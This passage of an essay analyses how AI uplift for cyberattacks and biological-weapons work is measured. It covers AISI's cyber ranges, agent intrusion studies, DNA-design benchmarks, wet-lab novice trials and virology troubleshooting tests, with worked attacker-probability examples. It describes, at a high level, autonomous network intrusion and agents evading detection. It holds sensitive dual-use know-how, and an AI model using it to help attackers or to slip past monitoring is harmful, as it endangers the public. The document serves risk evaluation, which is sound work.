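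The Last Ones had a planned route through it, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planned route. The models were given only an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Few attackers who had access to the model without its safeguards would be unable to afford that.

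AISI had switched those safeguards off, and its staff listed several other reasons for caution. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. One of the usual password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into, though they still had no login details. Mathur reports that the next version will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, so AISI can assess getting in separately from the steps that follow.

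AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Help Net Security reports AISI as saying that a person steering the agent could get better results, so the scores are minimums. They are a fair estimate of how much a complete beginner would gain on a network like this one. A professional's gain is harder to judge because nobody has published how often professionals break into Zero Energy without AI.

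### Steps that work separately but not together

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory used Cybench puzzles to measure uplift, reasoning that each puzzle corresponds to one technical skill in an attack. They used longer attacks to measure autonomy. This division is sensible, although a puzzle score doesn't account for what the user could already do.

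For the longer attacks, the researchers tested ten models from January 2026 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on single real-world software flaws, but only reached 0.59, even though a challenge counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. Its score fell to 0.37 when it faced several machines, often including secure ones, and to 0.133 when it had to break into one machine to reach the next. No model finished the longest chain. A few got into the first machine but then failed to use what they found there or lost track of the overall objective.

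The drop from 0.59 to 0.37 comes partly from information that single-step tests provide. Giving a model one vulnerable machine reveals that there is a flaw to find, while a real intruder has to work out which machines are worth attacking. A single-step test with a correct starting point therefore measures how well the model does a step after someone else has found where to start.

In *Autonomous Adversary* (May 2026), Mamun, Gaber and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor looked more closely at what goes wrong between steps. They tested five models on moving from machine to machine inside a simulated company network. The easier attack had nine steps and the harder one had ten. In some runs an expert supplied the plan, with a check for each step, while in others the model wrote its own plan or worked with no set structure.

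With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine steps of the easier attack, in 17 to 33 minutes. Without it, the model in the best fully autonomous run completed 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself, took more than three hours, and didn't reach the target file. On the harder attack, no model got past six of the ten steps even with the plan. These are the best results from several runs, so a typical attempt would do worse.

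Failures kept occurring in three places:

- **Keeping control of a machine.** Agents struggled to get their programs running on the intended machine and to keep them connected.
- **Changing identity.** Agents guessed or reused passwords, or assumed they had administrator rights, when they should have obtained the right credentials first.
- **Judging success.** Agents took partial results as proof that a step had worked and moved on too early.

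The last two are failures in joining steps, and a test that supplied a correct starting point would miss them. In one run the agent failed to get an administrator's credentials, carried on as if it had them, tried an old password that didn't work on the new machine, and never reached the objective. A person watching could have caught the mistake immediately, which suggests that a moderately competent user working with these models would have got further than the models did alone.

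The expert's plan is a form of human help. Mamun and colleagues compare the models to junior staff who do well with explicit instructions. A user who could write such instructions would have worked much faster, but a beginner would have had to use the models' own plans, which were much less reliable. This weakness may not have lasted, since the models date from late 2025 and the largest recorded run used about 1.25 million tokens, roughly an eightieth of what AISI allows. The Astra models solved Zero Energy without an expert's plan.

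One run also showed that a list of steps can include some that aren't necessary. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 20-task plan and failed to get the administrator's credentials, a task in the middle. It then found another way in and read the target file anyway. The run was incomplete by its step score, but an attacker would have had what he wanted. Testers who score steps have to decide in advance which ones are essential, and a capable model may reach the goal without completing them all.

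### Real defences

AISI's first two ranges had no defenders, and AISI noted that a model could set off alerts without penalty. Zero Energy added automated protection on the machines but had no staff to investigate alerts. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security his organisation commonly sees.

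Retries that have no consequences in a test can lead to detection when there are defenders. In the Canadian study, one agent needed nine attempts to complete a single step. If each failure carried a 10% chance of detection, the agent would have had only a 43% chance of getting through its eight failures undetected, yet the step would still count as a pass. Mamun and colleagues propose measuring how visible such agents are to standard monitoring tools, and Ghanem said that avoiding detection is probably the first thing he would check.

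In a whole-chain test, testers can add monitoring and stop the run if the monitoring detects the agent. A test of one isolated step has no later steps for detection to prevent, so it would need a separate score for how much attention the agent attracted. A success should count for more if the agent attracted less attention.

### Laboratory design tasks

Nobody can safely run the whole chain in biology, so the field has no equivalent of The Last Ones, and testers work almost entirely with single steps. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, built ABC-Bench, a set of three tasks for AI agents, which Anthropic and OpenAI have used to test their own models. In one task, the agent designs pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a given longer sequence. In another, it writes code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. The third concerns the checks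 that DNA suppliers run on orders.

SecureBio tested eight models and collected 175 hours of work by human experts for comparison, according to *ABC-Bench* (2026). The experts were biologists with PhDs, at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years in coding. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model beat the median expert on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on designing DNA pieces, and two other models scored perfectly on writing the robot code. The models did best on these two tasks, which have plenty of published instructions, and worse on the third, which had none.

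The models scored well on discrete tasks, but SecureBio notes that they did not automate the whole pathway. All three tasks involved programming in Python, where the human experts most often fell behind, so part of the models' lead reflects coding rather than biology. Writing robot code is not a bottleneck for a biologist who does the same work by hand. The code would be most useful to someone who has the robot but lacks the manual skill.

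An expert baseline is still useful because it replaces an invented number in the product model with a measured one, though only for one actor profile. The scores show that a model can beat a PhD biologist at these steps, but much of the concern about AI and biological weapons is about people with far less training. They would start from a lower level and could gain more, provided they could recognise a good design and use it. ABC-Bench doesn't test that, since no beginners took part.

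In June 2025, SecureBio tested one task in a real laboratory. The model o4-mini-high wrote the robot's code, and a human assistant supplied the kit's instructions, photographs of the equipment and any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs. This is evidence that the robot-code scores carry over to real equipment, at least when a person sets things up and reports problems. Three runs of a routine procedure can't show how well the model would perform in an improvised laboratory, where the equipment itself might be the bottleneck.

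### The physical steps that tests leave out

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined how eight companies tested their models for biological risk. It found that four had published nothing about such tests. The others relied heavily on written questions with automatic marking, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached near-perfect scores on most of the public tests of this kind.

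Their main criticism was that the tests miss the steps that sceptics think matter most. These are manual skill, which is a form of tacit knowledge, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting notice. Even the companies' trials with people were often text-based, so a participant could do well without touching any equipment.

Ho and Berg also thought the sceptics might overstate both points. Expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Some tacit knowledge isn't manual, so a high score on a test of practical know-how should be some evidence that a model could help. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore thought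 Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

Scores on single-step tests and whole-chain tests are informative in opposite directions. A low score on a single-step test is reassuring, because a model that can't do an essential step can't supply it to an attacker. A high score is ambiguous, since other steps may still stop the attacker. On a whole-chain test, a high score is alarming, but a low one leaves the question open. The two tests therefore work best together, and low scores on both are much more reassuring than a low score on either alone.

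Bryce Cai of SecureBio in effect replied to Epoch, without mentioning it, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025). He explained that each test aims to measure one specific capability, and that SecureBio combines tests into a suite to cover one route of attack. If a different route becomes more worrying, testers can recombine the same tests. On this view, it's a mistake to criticise a test of DNA design for ignoring manual skill, which the test isn't meant to measure. SecureBio similarly describes ABC-Bench as covering a small part of what an attacker would need, with many technical and logistical barriers outside it.

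This defence works well for a single test but less well for a suite. If every test in the suite runs on a computer, adding more such tests won't cover the physical steps, and near-perfect scores on all of them would still leave Ho and Berg's question open. Physical steps that stay hard would still limit the attacker's overall chance of success, but an analyst can rely on that limit only if the model gives no help with those steps, which a computer-based suite can't establish.

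Ho and Berg think that laboratory experiments with people are probably necessary to settle the matter. They concede that these may be too expensive to repeat for every new model, and suggest running them at regular intervals, such as every six months.

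## Trials with people, read step by step

The largest public experiment of the kind Ho and Berg wanted took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to a control group that had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

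The five tasks were harmless versions of the work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

The main measure was whether someone finished all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), so by that measure the models gave no help. The results for the individual tasks look different from this overall result. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Hong and colleagues report.

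| Task | Reached an intermediate standard, internet only | Reached it, with models | Finished, internet only | Finished, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | – | – | 59 of 76 | 63 of 77 |
| Growing cells | 49 | 58 | 42 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 22 | 14 | 12 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 10 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 14 | 5 | 8 |

People with models did better at finishing four of the five tasks. The gain was clearest in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group.

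Most of the help came early in a task. In DNA assembly, more people reached the intermediate standard with models, but only 12 of those 22 went on to finish, compared with 14 of 18 in the control group. The pattern was the same for measuring RNA, where 8 of the 14 who reached that standard with models finished, compared with 5 of 7 in the control group. The models may have helped weaker participants get further than they otherwise would have before they got stuck.

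Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who never starts a task counts as missing at every later step, so a single early lead is counted repeatedly.

To get a better estimate from so few successes, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after the trial. The estimated gain on a typical task was 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a slight loss. A 1.4-fold gain at each of ten independent steps would multiply to 29-fold over the whole project, so even a modest average could matter. But this average combines a task where AI models seemed to help with another where they seemed not to, and the value of the help depends on the hard steps.

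### Whether the hard step stayed hard or time ran out

The models may not have helped with the hardest step, or the trial may have been too small and too short to detect real help. The results for each task suggest that each explanation fits a different task.

The models don't seem to have helped people complete DNA assembly. Participants had to pick the right pieces and materials for a particular DNA sequence, and the models often got both wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to request the correct ones. The 95% interval for the effect on finishing runs from 0.42 to 1.69 times the control group's rate, so the models probably didn't double it. Since the core sequence included DNA assembly, at most the 12 people who assembled the DNA could have finished the core sequence, however much the models helped with the other steps.

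The trial was too small to show whether the models helped people produce the virus. There were fourteen successes with models and nine without, a 1.5-fold gain, but the interval runs from 0.72 to 3.29, so the models could have tripled the success rate or lowered it. Participants also had only 53 days, and they had to grow cells before they could start on the virus. Half of the control group had grown cells by day 45, while half of the group with models had done so by day 31, which left them more time for the virus. Of the people who grew cells, 26% with models and 21% without went on to produce the virus, so about half of the 1.5-fold gain came from more people growing cells.

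In a longer trial, the control group might have caught up, or the people with models might have used their head start to finish. An attacker with no deadline would care less about the two weeks saved than one who expects the police to come.

The main comparison, four finishers against five, is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence.

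In the control group, 14 people assembled DNA and 9 produced the virus. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect one or two people to have done both, but five did. People who were good at one task tended to be good at the other, so the product model, which multiplies the group's average success rates, gives too low a figure, as it did with the 100 imaginary gangs.

The trial also left out parts of a real project, so it did not test whether models help with those parts. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without combining them.

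### Ten people over three days

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial run by staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task of about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

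Three of the five participants with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Nearly all of the difference arose on the second day. On the first day, all five participants with the model succeeded, as did four of the five without it. On the second day, three of the remaining five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the remaining four without it. Everyone who reached the third day completed it. If the pattern is real, testing only the third day would have shown no uplift, but testing the second would have shown most of it.

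With only ten people, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Staff also gave brief help to anyone who got stuck, so the control group received some of what a model might have supplied. The count after two attempts is unreliable because Romero-Severson and colleagues report three successes for the control group, but the results they describe add up to two.

The pilot is more useful for its advice on design. Its researchers recommend a "segmented" trial, in which each participant attempts every part of the work, including those that come after a part they failed. This is like giving a model a correct starting point for each step. In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, 34 of the 76 people in the control group never finished growing cells, so the trial offers little evidence of how those 34 would have done with the virus.

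Romero-Severson and colleagues also want tasks that almost nobody can finish without the model, since a task the control group can already do leaves little room to measure uplift. That is sound advice for measuring a gain at a bottleneck, but such tasks would overstate how much the model helps with an average step.

### Questions and plans

Gains have been much larger in tests on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to more than 17%, though the abstract gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times.

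Ten people did all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with programming experience did the longer coding problems. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without, while specialists without AI scored 0.222. Novices with models outscored the specialists on three of the four tests that compared them.

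Models produced no gain on one long virology exercise, where the group with models scored 0.534 and the control group 0.582. The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which the exercise was based, so nobody had to find it. They think this explains the result, and the bottleneck account also predicts that a model adds little once everyone has the step it would have supplied. The evidence is imperfect because the human participants were missing part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

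Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. The worked example allowed for this, because an attacker who can't tell whether his own work or the model's is better may choose the worse one. Most participants (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Similarly, a forger who changes the model's French because a phrase looks odd to him will probably make the letter worse.

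Non-experts show a similar gain when they write instructions for laboratory work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Graders scored each plan out of ten, and a score under five meant that it lacked something essential. The novices only wrote the plans, and AISI's staff then carried out a selection of them in a laboratory to check that the scores made sense.

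Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes success as almost five times more likely with the model, which confuses odds with probability. If 5% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean 20% of the model group had, a fourfold gain. If 30% had, it would mean 67%, only a 2.2-fold gain.

The article also quotes AISI's internal finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a model. This may not contradict Hong and colleagues, because some novices in their trial also succeeded at hard tasks, including a few who had no model. Uplift depends on how much more often people succeed with a model than without one.

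Not every trial has found large gains in written work, however. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked people with a little relevant education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Specialists who didn't know which writers had used a model scored each step, such as obtaining materials or production, and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. They sometimes rated the instructions in plans written with a model as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

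Three differences between the studies may explain why this gain was narrower. Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. They asked for plans covering most of an attack, where a mistake in one step can spoil the rest, while AISI asked for one laboratory procedure. The studies also used different models. An earlier trial by RAND, a research organisation, also found no significant difference in the quality of biological attack plans, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

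### Why gains shrink in the laboratory

The simplest explanation for the overall pattern is that a participant in a written test can copy out the model's answer and get full marks without understanding it. In a laboratory, someone still has to do the work, and the tacit knowledge involved may be impossible to convey through chat.

That explanation is only partly right. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models helped most clearly with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They did not help with DNA assembly, which began with choosing the right pieces from written sequences. Participants could get good step-by-step instructions for a common procedure from the models, but not a correct answer for one specific sequence. How well the model's advice fitted the step mattered at least as much as whether the step was physical.

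Physical skill was also less scarce than the researchers expected. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a model, and three-quarters passed the liquid-measuring test. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If free videos already teach much of the manual work, a model will provide little uplift, even to someone who finds it useful.

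Participants may not have used all the help the models could offer. They had four hours of training with models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a dish of cells is an obvious thing to ask about. But participants who used the models more, or sent more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice might not have changed much.

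The DNA result looks the least likely to last. Zhang and colleagues' novices, even with models from the same period, scored 0.778 on a computer task that involved designing DNA pieces, against 0.167 for the control group. Those participants could program, which may have let them use the models for more than conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 later got a perfect score for designing DNA pieces in SecureBio's tests. If wrong sequences stopped Hong and colleagues' participants, a similar group with a newer model might get further, and producing the virus would then become the main obstacle. No public laboratory trial appears to have used a 2026 model, so nobody outside the companies and institutes can check this.

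In computer security, a person can usually run what the model writes immediately, so gains for novices may look more like those on the written tests. A trial could test this by giving the same practice network to people with and without a model and recording the last step each person completes. AISI's 32-step network already has the steps marked.

### Novices and skilled attackers

Both of the larger studies of weapons-related work recruited people with little relevant skill. Hong and colleagues accepted nobody with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the relevant science. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, who had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical skill with bacteria, would have been excluded from both.

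A model may help people like him most, because they lack fewer steps, and a trial on novices could badly miss this. In the worked example, Model A raised the skilled attacker's chance of finishing to 15.5%, but the less skilled attacker's to only 0.14%. In a trial of 77 less skilled people using Model A, probably nobody would finish. In a trial of 77 skilled people, about 12 would finish with Model A, and probably none without a model. The two trials would therefore give opposite impressions of the same model's danger.

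If a model has to supply nearly every step before novices succeed, it will by then have spent some time helping people who lacked only one or two steps. A developer that waits for novices to finish a project before tightening its safeguards would therefore act late.

The main argument for studying novices is that they are numerous. In the worked example, the skilled attacker's chance with Model A is 110 times the less skilled one's, so less skilled attackers would account for more successes if they outnumbered skilled ones by more than 110 to one, which they easily could. But many novices would be less capable than this. The skilled attacker's chance is about 6,600 times that of someone who has to rely on Model A for all ten steps. The comparison depends heavily on how capable the novices are, and results from a trial of university students in Boston may not generalize well to the typical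 person who wants to do harm.

The trials offer little support for the idea that skill increases the gain. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more from models when growing cells. If anything, the estimate suggested they benefited less. But the participants averaged under 5 points on a 30-point experience scale, so the study compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners, on the easiest of the core tasks.

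In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models beat specialists who had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The trial measured how much novices can improve with models. It didn't test how much better specialists would do with them, so it doesn't show that expertise no longer counts for much on written steps.

Trials on skilled people are harder to run. A biologist with three years of experience and one with twenty differ more than two novices usually do, and few biologists can spare eight weeks. Comparing each person's work with and without a model would reduce the effect of differences in experience. Gupta and colleagues did something like this with one group, who wrote a plan without a model on the first day and revised it with one on the second. But nobody revised a plan without a model, so part of any improvement could come from having a second day to think. A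 better design would give each specialist two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, in random order.

Such a trial would also have to record which steps each specialist could already do. If a model supplied a skill that only one participant in ten lacked, the average gain would be small. The researchers might then report that the model made little difference to specialists, even though it had removed the only thing stopping those who lacked the skill.

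## Troubleshooting as a step that models might supply

Suppose the varnish on the forger's painting dries cloudy. He followed his manual, which explains how to apply varnish but doesn't mention cloudiness. The cause could be a damp room, the wrong solvent, paint that was still wet underneath, or something in the old canvas. A picture restorer could probably identify the cause after asking him a question or two. The forger has to change one thing at a time, and each trial takes a week.

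Diagnosing a failure is a different skill from following instructions. Instructions describe how a process works when nothing goes wrong, and it can go wrong in more ways than anyone would write down. People mostly learn about these failures by failing themselves or by working beside someone who has, so much of the skill is tacit. The Soviet protocols that reached Stepnogorsk couldn't cover the problems that would come up with the weapon at a new site, because nobody had encountered them yet.

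Advice can help even when it isn't exact. If the cloudiness has twelve equally likely causes and each takes a week to check, the forger will need six and a half weeks on average to find the right one. Someone who could reliably narrow the list to three would cut that to two weeks.

The forger needs French for only two parts of his project, but something can go wrong in any part, so a model that diagnoses failures well might relieve several bottlenecks at once. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, OpenAI works from the hypothesis that learning laboratory skills is one of the main bottlenecks for novices who want to make known biological weapons. It singles out tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

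### Retries with a diagnosis

The earlier table of retries assumed that every attempt at a step has the same chance of success. But an attacker who understands why his last attempt failed should do better on the next one. Take the skilled attacker from the worked example, who has a 0.05 chance at each of his two bottlenecks. Give him Model C, which can't carry out any step and doesn't improve his first attempts. It only helps him work out what went wrong, so that after a failure at a bottleneck his chance on each later attempt is 0.3 instead of 0.05. These numbers are invented too. With k attempts, his chance of getting through a bottleneck is

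1 − 0.95 × 0.7^(k − 1)

| Attempts per step | One bottleneck, alone | One bottleneck, with C | Whole project, alone | Whole project, with C | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.11% | 0.11% | none |
| 2 | 9.8% | 33.5% | 0.88% | 10.4% | 12-fold |
| 3 | 14.3% | 53.5% | 2.0% | 28.3% | 14-fold |
| 5 | 22.6% | 77.2% | 5.1% | 59.6% | 12-fold |
| 10 | 40.1% | 96.2% | 16.1% | 92.5% | 5.7-fold |

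A tester who allowed one attempt per step would find that Model C adds nothing, and Model C's own end-to-end success rate is zero. It also doesn't help an attacker who really gets only one attempt, such as an intruder whom defenders would remove after his first mistake.

Much of the gain comes from using the same skill at both bottlenecks. If Model C could diagnose failures at only one of them, five attempts per step would give the attacker a 17.5% chance of success instead of 59.6%.

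The "alone" columns probably overstate the chance of success, because someone who doesn't know what he did wrong may do it again. If he repeated the same mistake every time, five attempts at a bottleneck would be no better than one, and his chance of finishing would be 0.25%. Model C's gain would then be about 240-fold. Most people's chances would fall between 0.25% and the figure in the table, since people vary their method even when guessing.

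The calculation also assumes that a model diagnoses failures equally well at both bottlenecks. If it raises the chance of success on a retry to 0.55 at one bottleneck and leaves it at 0.05 at the other, the average is still 0.3, but with five attempts the attacker finishes only 21.7% of the time. An evaluator would need a troubleshooting score for each stage, because a single average can't show how much a model would help with a whole project.

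### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this skill is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. They developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions concern practical laboratory work. TakeOverBench's score-tracking page *Biological weapons development* says the designers wanted to test knowledge that competent work requires and that is hard to find by searching the web.

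Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with a picture, and offers between four and ten statements about it. A person or model gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right one time in sixteen, and a question with ten statements right about one time in a thousand.

Thirty-six expert virologists took the test, answering questions in their own specialities with access to the internet, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that o3 also outscored 94% of the experts on the questions in each expert's own field.

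Strict marking partly explains the experts' low average score of 22.1%. Disagreement among experts may explain some of the rest, because laboratories have different habits and two competent virologists can answer a practical question differently. Other virologists reviewed the questions, which should have removed those most open to disagreement.

Scores rose quickly for about a year and have since levelled off. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI measured 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. SecureBio tested an early version of the same model and got 57.8%, the highest it had seen, excluding questions the model refused. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reported mixed changes on its biology benchmarks, with no distinct jump.

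Marking whole questions right or wrong makes the gap between experts and models look wider than it is. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, a score of 22.1% would mean judging 74% of the statements correctly, and a score of 55.8% would mean judging 89% correctly. That is still a large lead. But a virologist who misjudges one statement in five may know nearly enough to fix the experiment, and she scores zero on the question, the same as someone who knows nothing.

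### Other tests by companies and by UK AISI

OpenAI uses the VCT as one of four tests to help assess whether a model could help novices make known biological weapons. It sets a threshold for each test based on how well experts did.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
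| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses well-known published procedures with a gross error added, and requires a short written answer. TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors in 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that aren't available online. GPT-6 Astra beat the threshold on the private procedures and missed it on the public ones, which is surprising because it may have read the public ones in training. The reason may be that a good experimenter can easily spot gross errors, which raises the threshold more than it raises the model's score.

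Beating the most common answer of a group of experts is usually a harder threshold to meet than beating one expert, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

The last column matters most for the 60-question test, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The test covers all five stages OpenAI distinguishes in creating a biological threat, so it comes closest to checking whether one model can diagnose failures throughout a project, though OpenAI reports only an overall score. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 questions correctly and declined or avoided 16 others. OpenAI treats those 16 as correct to get an upper limit on what the model knows.

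GPT-Rosalind-6, a later version for approved biology laboratories, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of these questions, against 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and got 78.3% right. Counting its refusals as correct gives 85.0%. Because the weights are the same, both models' real ability on this test is probably between 78% and 85%, and the 90% figure for GPT-6 Astra is too high. The experts' 80% is within that range, so the models are about level with them. One question on this short test is worth 1.7 points.

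OpenAI suspects that this test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated, meaning that better models will no longer score much higher, and it is considering retiring both. It still used them in October, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). When scores on a test level off at around half marks, some of its official answers are probably debatable.

UK AISI tests models on its own troubleshooting questions, which require written answers. PhD-level experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that UK AISI tested could. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts' in relative terms, or roughly 83% of the marks in biology. Other language models marked the answers, and UK AISI says that checking the reliability of this marking is a significant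 part of its continuing work.

Anthropic's evidence on its own models is more mixed. *RSP Evaluations* reports that participants in its virology uplift trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Users of the stronger model had about a third fewer failures, but someone would still have to find and fix the remaining four or so. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not reached the company's threshold for new ones, partly because the model's weaknesses limit how well it can stand in for scarce human experts.

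### What experts thought a high score would mean

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how such test results would change the risk of an epidemic. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

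Most of those surveyed expected that to happen after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had already done it.

Taken literally, the forecast implies that the median expert should at that point have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But they could instead decide that the test was easier for language models than they had assumed, and that passing it means less. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s also imagines it alongside everything else AI will be able to do by then, so part of the forecast rise may come from those other abilities.

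Another survey figure suggests that the experts didn't sharply separate doing well on a test from succeeding in a laboratory. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%, slightly below the figure for the written test. The two estimates can be consistent, because a model that troubleshoots like a top team might also help skilled people with other viruses, and the difference is small for medians of rough guesses. But a test score would normally be much weaker evidence of danger than thousands of people succeeding in a laboratory, and these estimates don't reflect that.

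The survey's best-known good news, that safeguards lowered the forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, also comes from the influenza scenario. The lower forecast assumed that developers protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% figure shortly before the 0.4% figure, so a reader could easily mistake 1.5% for the starting point.

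Later evidence favours the second reaction to o3's score, at least for novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters about the Cambridge laboratory trial and found that the models helped people with laboratory work less than most forecasters had expected. Forecasters had, however, underestimated how soon models would pass the test.

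### From a test question to a failed experiment

In a Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) question, someone has already done the hard part by noticing that the experiment failed, picking out the details that matter, and describing them in the right vocabulary. A novice has to notice the problem himself in a dish that looks much like yesterday's, describe it without knowing which details are relevant, and then decide whether to believe the answer.

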